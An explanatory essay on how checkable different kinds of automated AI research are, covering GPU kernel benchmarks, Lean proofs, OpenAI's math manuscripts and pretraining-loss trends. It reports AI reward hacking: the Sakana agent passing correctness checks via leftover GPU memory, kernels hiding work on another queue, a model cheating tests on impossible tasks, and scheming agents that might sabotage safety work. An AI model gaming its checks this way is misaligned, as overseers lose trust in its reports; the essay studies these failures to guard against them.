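# Which parts of automated AI research can be checked, and where errors are likely to build up unnoticed

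## What feedback and drift mean in AI research

Automated AI research is research on AI systems in which AI agents propose, run or interpret the experiments. A research agent is an AI model that works through many steps with tools such as code, computing power and literature search. The companies that build the most capable models now use such agents in their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing over a growing share of AI development to AI systems.

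AI research falls into roughly six kinds of work. Systems code makes models train and run quickly on GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and later training turns that model into a usable assistant or agent. Evaluation measures what a model can do and how it behaves. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. Alignment research tries to make models act as their developers and users intend. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, instead divides the work into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and lists over sixty tasks under them. A project of one kind can span several phases. For example, an interpretability project includes writing code, which may crash if it is wrong, and deciding which question to pursue, which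 produces no error message if the choice is poor.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026, but high-level planning was a minimal part of the agents' output and people still set the priorities. In October, OpenAI's agents finished an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that success varied widely by task. Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, on an index that relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

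### Six properties of feedback

How far anyone can trust the output of automated AI research depends on whether its mistakes are caught. Feedback is any result from outside the researcher's judgement that can show a claim to be wrong, such as a crash or a failed prediction. A colleague's opinion counts only to the extent that it rests on something the colleague has checked. The same applies to grades from another AI model. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) found that such grades are used at massive scale in filtering training data, in safety training and in marking solutions.

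Two accounts, one from AI and one from psychology, explain most of the difference between strong and weak feedback. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a 2025 essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, starts from the fact that some tasks are far easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, while checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Other claims are easy to make but take years to test, such as the claim that a diet of bison and broccoli would benefit a whole population. Preparation can make checking easier, because once someone has written an answer key or a thorough set of test cases for a program, each later check takes almost no effort.

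Wei concludes from this that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, which he calls verifier's law. He names five properties that make a task verifiable: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the verdict closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked instead of only passed or failed.

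Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks (standard test sets) that researchers have proposed, and that most of these are easy to check. This supports the claim that AI can learn easy-to-check tasks, but it barely tests whether AI does worse on hard-to-check ones, because few of those become benchmarks. Wei himself remarks that a benchmark lacking the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Nobody has measured the relation either, so "proportional" is a figure of speech. Even a weaker version of the law matters for research, because it means that training gives agents less practice, and leaves them less skilled, at work where mistakes are harder to catch.

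Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, reached a similar conclusion by studying human experts. Klein had spent much of his career studying the successes of fire commanders and nurses, Kahneman the failures of professional judgement, and they expected to disagree. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must offer valid cues, meaning stable links between what the expert can observe and what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. Experts making long-range political forecasts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, because the cues they needed did not exist.

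A person's confidence does not show whether their judgement is reliable. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. The training school's statistics showed that his assessments had negligible value, but he still felt just as strongly that he understood each candidate. People can also be skilled at one part of their profession and not another. Auditors who are expert with accounts receivable may do much worse with signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein wrote about people, so applying their conditions to AI agents is an inference. It seems fair because an agent's judgement also comes from past cases in which something marked the answer right or wrong. If so, a good record in writing code is little reason to trust the same agent's view of what an experiment means.

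The table turns these accounts into properties for scoring any check. Wei's "many at once" becomes "cheap" because computing cost often limits the number of checks in AI research. The table omits his ranking of solutions because it helps training more than it helps expose a false claim.

| Property | A check has it when | Strong example | Weak example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | competent people agree on the verdict | whether a program crashes | whether a result is interesting |
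| Fast | the verdict arrives in time to change the next attempt | running a set of software tests | following dieters for years |
| Cheap | one can afford to check many attempts | marking answers against a key | training a full-size model |
| Low in noise | the same work gets nearly the same verdict twice | checking a sudoku | the outcome of one poker hand |
| Close to what one cares about | passing means that one has the thing one wanted | a race, if one wants the fastest runner | an interview, if one wants a good officer |
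| Safe to obtain | a failed test does no serious harm | losing a practice game of chess | sending a crew into a burning building to see if it holds |

Wei treats noise and closeness as one property, but they need separate treatment because repetition reduces only noise. A good poker bet often loses, but over thousands of hands the better player comes out ahead. Repetition doesn't help when the check itself is misleading. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments where this happens. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands, he infected them. His feedback was objective, easy to get and consistent, and each new case made him more confident that he could predict the disease.

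Neither account lists safety, which needs to be a separate property because a check can do well on the other five and still be too dangerous to run. Sending a crew into the burning building settles within minutes, and beyond dispute, whether the structure will hold, and it tests exactly the thing of interest. Fire commanders build up part of their experience from imagined or simulated fires, which are safer but less realistic. Alignment researchers face a similar trade-off because, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, nobody can safely release a possibly dangerous system to see whether it does harm.

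### Scores and the things they stand for

Some research tasks have a clear criterion of success, and others need judgement. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute call the two ends of this range crisp (such as proving a theorem) and fuzzy (such as deciding what a paper implies). A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge, as when people correctly identify a photograph of a bus even though nobody can specify exactly what makes it one. Fuzzy tasks are a problem when human judgement errs systematically, because a second opinion then tends to repeat the error.

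In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith places normal science, where hypotheses make predictions that can fail, between "number-go-up" work, where the question is whether a metric improved, and conceptual research, where people can do little except think the matter over. He counts much of alignment research as normal science and is fairly hopeful about it, because humanity has a good record of evaluating such work. Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful. They argue that tasks that look well defined involve many small judgement calls. An agent that probes a model for bad behaviour must choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation and how to interpret what the model did. These choices affect the final conclusion more in some cases than in others, and most of the disagreement is about how much they matter.

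A score is often a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what one cares about. To judge how close AI is to doing AI research, forecasters have relied on trends in computing power, or on the length of the tasks that AI can finish, because these are easy to measure. Epoch AI objects that tuning one small model is a long way from coordinating five projects with no clear criterion of success. Better data do not solve this problem. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an assessment by METR, an independent evaluation group, which found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the figure may not hold for messier work.

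Goodhart's law, which takes its name from the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A laboratory that promoted its researchers by lines of code written would get long programs. Cheating is not necessary; picking the best score is enough. Suppose that the score of a training recipe is

S = Q + E,

where Q is its true quality and E an unrelated error, and that both vary across recipes in the same way. The recipe with the top score then owes, on average, half of its lead over the typical recipe to error. An agent that tries a thousand recipes instead of ten will find a larger lead and, along with it, a larger error. Human approval is open to the same effect. Training on human feedback rewards agents for work that looks right to reviewers, Bowkis and colleagues argue, so the surviving errors tend to be the ones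 that reviewers miss.

A held-out test guards against part of this. The researcher keeps some data away from whoever does the work and uses it only to score the finished product. A spam filter, for instance, is graded on messages its builder never saw, and a filter that has merely memorised the old messages does badly. Some research doesn't need such a test. Wei gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google system that guesses and checks on a large scale, working on a problem such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. A packing that fits is all anyone wants from it. A held-out test matters when the score is based on only a sample of something larger, but it can't fix a badly chosen sample. If all the messages date from last year, a perfect grade is weak evidence that the filter will catch next year's spam.

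Reward hacking means raising the score in ways that do not serve the task's purpose. For example, an agent told to make a program pass its tests can delete the tests instead of repairing the program. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7, a model it has since replaced, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks.

### Drift

Drift is the gradual build-up of false or misdirected conclusions that nothing in the research process corrects. Every science produces some wrong results. Drift begins when other work builds on one of them and no check catches the error.

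Drift takes three forms. Suppose a team reports that a new mix of training data makes a model more honest, based on its quiz scores. In the first form, a false result enters the literature. The scoring script has a bug and the model is no more honest than before, but others accept the finding. In the second, readers over-interpret a true result. The quiz scores did rise, but readers conclude that the model will also report honestly on a week of unsupervised work, which the quiz didn't test. Counting five studies that share the quiz as five separate confirmations is a version of the same mistake. In the third, research effort goes to the wrong question. Every report is accurate and modestly worded, but the field spends two years raising quiz scores because quizzes are easy to score, while nobody studies long unsupervised jobs.

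Bowkis and colleagues similarly distinguish between faulty research outputs, faulty combination of sound ones, and poor steering of a whole body of research. The distinction matters because a remedy for one problem may not help with another. Repeating the quiz with a newly written script would expose the bug but not the over-interpretation, since the scores would rise again. Reviewers can't detect misdirected effort by looking for false statements in papers, because it doesn't produce any.

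Fields do recover from drift. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium through which light was supposed to travel. They gave it up after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. They were able to correct the error because an experiment could contradict the hypothesis. Bowkis and colleagues argue more generally that repeated rounds of work correct errors well where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well elsewhere.

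An agent could also put errors into research on purpose. Researchers say that a model is scheming when it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, and a scheming agent might sabotage safety work or hold back good ideas. Carlsmith treats this danger separately from ordinary evaluation failures, since a check that catches accidental errors may not stop an agent that is trying to get past it. The cases that follow concern honest errors. In a typical example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent names a test for scheming "scheming_test.py", which reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Reward hacking is also included, although "honest" describes it poorly, as long as the agent has no hidden aim beyond the score.

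The cases start with GPU code and formal proofs, followed by pretraining efficiency, benchmark scores and alignment research with a score. Psychology comes next, as a comparison from outside AI, and the last cases are interpretability, open-ended research questions and overall safety assessments.

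## GPU code and formal proofs: results a machine can check

A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, across thousands of a GPU's processing units at once. Training a model repeats the same few operations many times, so a slightly faster kernel can save a lot of computing. Kernels are hard to write mainly because the chip does arithmetic much faster than it fetches numbers from its main memory. A good kernel therefore cuts the tables into tiles that fit into a smaller, faster memory.

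Checking a kernel is much simpler. An engineer keeps a slower version that is known to work, called the reference, gives both programs the same random inputs and compares the outputs. The two rarely agree to the last digit, because computers round after each step and the order of the steps affects the rounding. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes out as 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 comes out as 1. The check therefore allows a small difference. A kernel passes if each of its outputs y is close enough to the reference output r:

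|y − r| ≤ a + b|r|,

where a and b are tolerances that the engineer chooses. The engineer then times both programs over many runs. All of this takes seconds or minutes, costs little and gives nearly the same verdict each time, and a broken kernel on a test machine harms nobody.

In 2025, Ouyang, Guo and colleagues at Stanford turned this procedure into KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 tasks. In each task, a model is given code in PyTorch, the most common software library for training models, and has to write a faster kernel that does the same thing. The main score, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the kernel is correct and more than p times as fast as the PyTorch version. At launch, the best models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks.

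### Gains that held up in use

The best-known success is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each new version, and the best versions go into the prompts for the next round. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system found a better way to divide matrices into blocks in a multiplication kernel used to train Gemini models. This made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

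The two figures differ because the kernel accounts for only part of training time. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time, so a 1% saving overall implies that this kernel took up about 5% of training time. Kernel speed is a proxy for training cost, but engineers can convert a gain in speed into a saving in cost.

The team also guarded against gains that existed only on the test inputs. They collected table sizes that Google's engineers used in practice, let AlphaEvolve optimise on half of them and kept the other half for testing. AlphaEvolve also made a second kernel, which computes the attention step in a language model, 32% faster. The team checked this kernel's code on random inputs during the search, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's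 data centres. The rule first did well in a simulator, and measurements after Google adopted it showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. That measurement is stronger evidence than any benchmark score, because the recovered capacity is what Google wanted.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul et al., 2026) reported that a model that kept training while it worked on a single problem wrote kernels up to twice as fast as the best earlier entries in a public competition. A competition adds a safeguard because entrants do not control the code that scores them.

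### The Sakana episode

On 20 February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that wrote kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's GPU programming language. The agent worked on the KernelBench tasks, and Sakana announced speedups of 10 to 100 times over common PyTorch operations.

Within about a day, users of the social network X had rerun some of the published kernels. One kernel with a reported speedup of about 150 times turned out to be roughly three times slower than PyTorch. Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, posted that the company's o3-mini model had found the kernel's bug in 11 seconds.

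The kernel had passed because the evaluation code ran the PyTorch reference first and left the correct answer in the GPU's memory. When the kernel then requested memory for its own output, it received the block that still held that answer, so it could return the right numbers while doing almost none of the calculation. It failed when users ran it before the reference. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit that let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The company tightened its evaluation code and said it would revise the paper.

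This was reward hacking, though nothing suggests that the agent had any aim beyond its score. An evolutionary search keeps whatever scores best, and a kernel that skips the computation will always look faster than one that does it. Agents doing alignment research have exploited their scoring in similar ways.

Outsiders caught the error quickly for reasons that don't apply to most research. Sakana had published the kernels, anyone with a suitable GPU could run them in minutes, and a 150-fold gain over well-tuned software was hard to believe. If the same flaw had produced a reported gain of 10%, nobody would have had a reason to look for it.

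A check can only test what its author wrote down. Sakana's evaluation code tested whether the output memory held the right numbers, but Sakana wanted to know whether the kernel had calculated them. When people trying to do the job wrote kernels, correct output had always meant that the kernel calculated it, so the difference did no harm until an automated search process optimized for high scores by any route.

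The tolerance can leave a similar gap. KernelBench originally set both a and b to 0.01. If all of a task's correct outputs lie between −0.01 and 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros passes. METR noticed this kind of problem before the Sakana episode and left out tasks whose correct outputs were too close to zero to test anything in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025).

Programs can also exploit the way their speed is measured. A GPU can work on several queues of jobs at once, but KernelBench timed only the main queue. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues found that 82 of the 250 programs from their own training run had moved work to another queue, which produced an apparent 18-fold speedup with no real improvement.

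Later benchmarks closed many of these gaps. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), by Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana, introduced robust-kbench, which tests each kernel under more varied conditions. The accompanying agent uses language models to screen kernels for errors before running them. *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026), by Xing and colleagues, draws its test inputs from records of real use, so its scores are closer to the speed a company would see in practice. Each of these fixes addresses a known exploit, but a finite set of tests can't show that no others exist.

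### What a formal proof guarantees

Formal proof does not rely on a sample of inputs. A proof assistant is a program that checks a mathematical argument step by step, once somebody has written it in the program's own precise language. The most widely used is Lean, which dates from 2013. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where nobody can personally verify every result their work builds on.

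Lean can also check software. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, describes in *Lean* (2026) how a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The new version passed the library's tests, and the AI then proved the code correct for every possible input. Such a proof guarantees that the program will never violate the property it covers, which passing a thousand random tests can't guarantee for a kernel.

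The guarantee depends on a small core program that checks every step of the finished proof. Users can also export a proof and have a separate program check it again. Nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof, so it doesn't matter if an AI wrote it after a thousand failed attempts. In an example de Moura gives, the mathematicians Alexeev and Mixon resolved a problem with a $1,000 prize and had ChatGPT write the Lean proof.

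*Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, noze's review of a release of ten formal proofs, explains the main shortcuts that weaken Lean's guarantee. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean will then accept everything built on that step. An author can also add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Some commands leave part of the checking to the compiler, which is much larger than the usual checker and more likely to contain a bug. A reader can search for all of these automatically, and the ten main files contained none.

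No such search can establish that the formal statement means what its author intended. Lean defines subtraction on the natural numbers so that 3 − 5 equals 0. "A difference between two numbers is never negative" is therefore a theorem about Lean's natural numbers, although it is false in ordinary arithmetic. A theorem can also have contradictory assumptions, which make it true but uninformative. noze points out that a mistake of this kind produces no warning and leaves a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Sakana's evaluation code has the same gap, but it is much narrower here because a person has to read only one statement and its definitions, instead of a proof that may run to hundreds of pages.

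Software has the same problem. A natural specification for a compression program is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it.

AI systems now often write the formal statement too. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how researchers give a problem in ordinary language to a system from the company Axiom. The system translates the problem into Lean and develops a proof, and a separate checker verifies each step of the proof. The checker doesn't verify the translation, so a person still has to compare the Lean statement with the original question.

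### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. According to the Xena Project, which promotes the use of Lean, about 45% of the papers (roughly 325) came with proof code that a computer can check. That leaves almost 400 that somebody has to read. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that results without a formal proof might contain mistakes. Each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. An expert referee can easily spend more than three hours on one paper, so checking the unformalised papers now takes more human effort than writing them.

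OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, before a sign error in one of them could have any lasting effect. The error invalidated that paper's argument and, with it, a construction that the other two used (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

The three papers almost certainly lacked complete formal proofs. Lean would have rejected an argument that failed because of a wrong sign, and if there had been a valid formal proof by another route, the theorem would still be true. The two dependent papers could in principle have included Lean code that assumed the first paper's result. Lean would have accepted that code, because it checks only whether conclusions follow from the assumptions. A "checked in Lean" label is therefore informative only if the reader also knows what the code assumes.

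Proofs in ordinary prose need expert checking, and experts take longer than a machine and sometimes overturn an earlier verdict. OpenAI attempted all ten research-level problems in a test called First Proof. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that after expert feedback the company considered at least five of its attempts likely to be correct. Experts had found an error in another attempt that OpenAI had been confident about, and several more were still under review.

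### Easy to check, hard to do

Strong feedback shows that an attempt has failed, but it doesn't make the next one succeed. OpenAI's November 2026 report on its own research, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, contains an example. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without human intervention in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, but in 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users. Engineers can test this code much as they test a kernel, by comparing its outputs and measuring its speed. The low success rate therefore probably reflects the difficulty of the work, since the code must stay correct and fast inside a large existing system while many people use it.

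The rates are estimates by an AI. According to OpenAI's September report, an AI agent classified researchers' sessions as successes or failures, and the company measured difficulty by the time a person would need. It counted only tasks whose real outcome the classifier could establish. In the November report, OpenAI updated the method for its comparison over time and cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand to agents.

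Leaving out uncertain cases favours work with clear outcomes, so the overall rates are a poor guide to tasks where nobody can tell whether the agent succeeded. The 25% would leave out a job that an agent finished after one correction from a researcher, so some of the other 75%, which Udinmwen describes as failures, may have succeeded with help. Such help was common in the September data, where more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

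The 79% may be the less reliable of the two figures. Epoch AI's list of research tasks describes monitoring as watching runs in progress, catching problems and getting the run working properly again. If the run is healthy at 80 of 100 inspections, an agent that always reports "no problem" is right 80% of the time. A fault it misses may not surface for days, whereas serving code that crashes or slows down is hard to mistake for a success.

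A low success rate matters less where results are easy to check, because an agent can try again. If each attempt at a piece of serving code had an independent 25% chance of working, ten attempts would produce at least one working version 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰). Real attempts at the same task tend to fail for the same reasons, so the true figure would be lower. Retrying also requires a sound test, because with one like Sakana's, each attempt would give the agent another chance to find the loophole.

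## Pretraining efficiency: whether small-scale gains hold at large scale

Engineers can test a finished kernel on the chips where it will run, but people who design pretraining recipes rarely have such a direct test. A recipe is everything that determines how a model learns during pretraining: its architecture, its data and its optimizer, the rule for adjusting the model's internal numbers after each batch of text. The decisive test is a full-size training run. The largest runs take three to four months by outside estimates, as the forum user gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform*. A company can afford few of them, so researchers try their ideas on small models and extrapolate.

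They extrapolate from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.25, its loss on that token is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. At a probability of 0.5, the loss would be 0.69. The loss on a whole text is the average over its N tokens:

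L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers also call this average log-perplexity.

Pretraining loss on a small model is some of the best feedback in AI research. Nobody has to judge the model's predictions, because the text contains the right answers. A run takes minutes or hours, and a failed run wastes only computing time. Two runs of the same recipe end with slightly different losses because they start from different random numbers, but researchers can repeat a small run and average the results. The main weakness is that a gain on the small model may not hold on the large one they want to improve.

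### The compute efficiency gain

Researchers measure a new training recipe by its compute efficiency gain, the factor by which it cuts the computation needed to reach the same loss as the old recipe. If the old recipe takes 300 GPU-hours to reach a certain loss and the new one takes 100, the gain is 3. They compare computation at equal loss because training a bigger model for longer also lowers the loss, even if the recipe is no better.

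This gain can change with scale. Some of the loss is irreducible, because no model can foresee every next word. The rest, the reducible loss, tends to fall as a power of the computation C. Suppose that C is measured in units of the small test run and that the reducible loss is

C^-0.050 under the old recipe and 0.96·C^-0.048 under the new one.

On the small run, where C = 1, the new recipe's reducible loss is 4% lower. That is a large improvement, because doubling the computation under the old recipe lowers the reducible loss by only 3.4%. To find the gain at any scale, let C′ be the computation that the old recipe needs to match the new recipe at C:

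C′^-0.050 = 0.96·C^-0.048.

Raising both sides to the power of −20 gives C′ = 2.26·C^0.96, so

gain = C′/C = 2.26·C^-0.04.

| Computation, in small runs | Reducible loss, old recipe | Reducible loss, new recipe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.960 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.689 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.501 | 0.495 | 1.30 |
| about 700,000,000 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 1.00 |

The new recipe saves 56% of the computation on the small run and 23% on a run a million times that size. Beyond about 7×10⁸ times the size of the small run, it needs more computation than the old recipe. A factor of a million is realistic, because small experiments often use around 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations and Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, a model from 2023, took about 2×10²⁵.

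In this example the researchers measured the small run correctly, and their only mistake would be to assume that the gain of 2.26 holds at every scale. A few more small runs might not reveal the mistake, because a hundredfold increase in computation changes the ratio between the two reducible losses by less than 1%, and a little noise can hide that trend.

Small runs can also lead researchers to reject a good idea. A recipe with a reducible loss of 1.02·C^-0.052 needs 49% more computation than the old recipe on the small run. It matches the old recipe at about 20,000 times the computation, and at a million times its gain is 1.17. A team that screens ideas on small models would discard it and probably never discover the mistake, because nobody would train a large model with it.

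*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) shows that even after a full-size run, the measured gain from a better recipe depends on the scale of the comparison. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another, using a better recipe, with 3×10²⁵ in 2026. The old recipe would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the gain is about 3.3. But if the company runs the new recipe with only 10²⁵ operations, the old recipe needs 2.5×10²⁵ to match it, so the gain is 2.5. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold gains per year rest on the first calculation. The second is more useful for predicting what better recipes would achieve if the supply of chips stopped growing.

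### Agents that search for better recipes

Small runs suit agents because an agent can read the loss and try again without waiting for a person. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a program in which an agent edits the training code of a small language model. It trains the model for five minutes on one GPU and keeps the edit if the loss on held-out text falls. The agent runs about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred overnight.

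Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on nanochat, his own small model. The agent tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that lowered the loss. He then applied these to a model with twice as many layers, and they still helped. Together they cut the time nanochat took to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

Retesting on the larger model was important because an agent that keeps the best of 700 trials also keeps some that were just lucky. The result is good evidence that the changes still help when the model is modestly larger, but much weaker evidence that they would help commercial models, which take months to train. The five-minute limit may also favour changes that speed up the start of training, and these don't always give the lowest loss at the end.

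The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest with similar feedback. Since May 2024, entrants have competed to train a model with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. They cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3 minutes within about a year. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao et al., 2025) turned 19 of the records into tasks for agents. In each task, the agent received the code for one record and had to reproduce the improvement that led to the next. Agents at the time struggled even with detailed hints.

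Agents have since worked on the speedrun itself. Timing their code is a reliable way to tell whether it is faster, but not how much of the idea was theirs, because their training data may include the contest's public code and the research papers behind it. The list of records leaves out failed attempts, so nobody can calculate an agent's success rate from it.

### Retests of earlier gains

Human researchers had trouble getting improvements to transfer long before AI agents began doing research. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues tested many published changes to the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models, in a single codebase. Most did not meaningfully improve performance, and those that did were mostly small adjustments or had been developed in that same codebase. The original papers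 may have measured real improvements, but many of these evidently depended on details of the code or the task.

Optimizers are a more recent example. The third record in the NanoGPT speedrun came from a new optimizer called Muon, and papers had claimed that various new optimizers trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, with the settings of each carefully tuned.

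Much of the claimed advantage came from comparisons with poorly tuned baselines. Tuning only the learning rate of a commonly used AdamW baseline made training up to twice as fast on a small model, so a new optimizer that was twice as fast as the untuned baseline might have been no faster than a tuned one. Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of optimizers could change between the middle and the end of a run, so researchers who stop runs early to save money can choose the wrong optimizer.

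Some of the advantage was real, but it shrank as models grew. The best optimizers, including Muon, were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models and only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. Commercial models are far larger, and the study can't establish whether the remaining advantage disappears at that size. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 with a version of Muon in 2025, which shows that the method works at that size but doesn't show how much computation it saves.

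Other gains grow with scale. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce this by removing important innovations from small models and measuring how much each had contributed. The innovations they tested accounted for a factor of less than 10, and they estimated that those they had not tested contributed another factor of less than 10. Most of the gap came from replacing LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time, with transformers. The advantage of transformers over LSTMs grows with computation, and once Gundlach and colleagues allowed for this, they could account for a factor of 6,930.

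They found that the gains from many of the other innovations changed little with scale, which is encouraging for anyone who relies on small runs. But the most valuable innovation in the period was also the one that small runs underestimated most. An agent that tests thousands of ideas at one small size could find many valid improvements and still miss the next innovation like it.

### A clear fall in loss with a disputed cause

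Once a company has trained a full-size model, it can measure the loss directly, but explaining the result is harder. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's base models (models that have finished pretraining but not the later stages) on a fixed set of held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. Pachocki (2026) proposed this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a common basis for safety standards. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76.

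Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Nine months at the new rate lowers the loss by 0.12, more than the 0.07 from three years at the old rate. METR puts the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

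The newer models very probably predict this code better, but the exact size of the change is less certain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the held-out dataset is small and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 18. If the old tokenizer divides the passage into 20 tokens, the average loss per token is 0.90. If the new one divides it into 18 longer tokens, the average is 1.00, although the model predicts the passage equally well. If uncorrected, such a change could have hidden progress in 2024 and made the later fall look more abrupt. Mowshowitz thinks the curve's shape could be an artefact of measurement, but doubts it.

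If the loss is falling faster because agents are finding better recipes, better agents could keep it falling quickly. gw proposes a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the improvements that human researchers had accumulated, and used computing power that it had not been able to exploit before. The loss would fall quickly for a while, then more slowly once the backlog ran out.

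gw does not claim that this is definitely true, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. The timing fits, because the bend in METR's trend line comes at about the same point as the new model. Anthropic's loss curve, published on 4 December, offers some further support. Techkoll relays METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling while OpenAI's was relatively flat. A backlog at OpenAI would produce that difference. It would not explain why Anthropic's loss sped up at all, so the two companies may also share a cause, such as larger training runs or help from agents.

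The published losses can't settle the matter because they don't show how much computation each model used. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis, so that researchers could start to separate the effect of better recipes from that of bigger runs. They would still need records of the research to establish whether people or agents had found the recipes.

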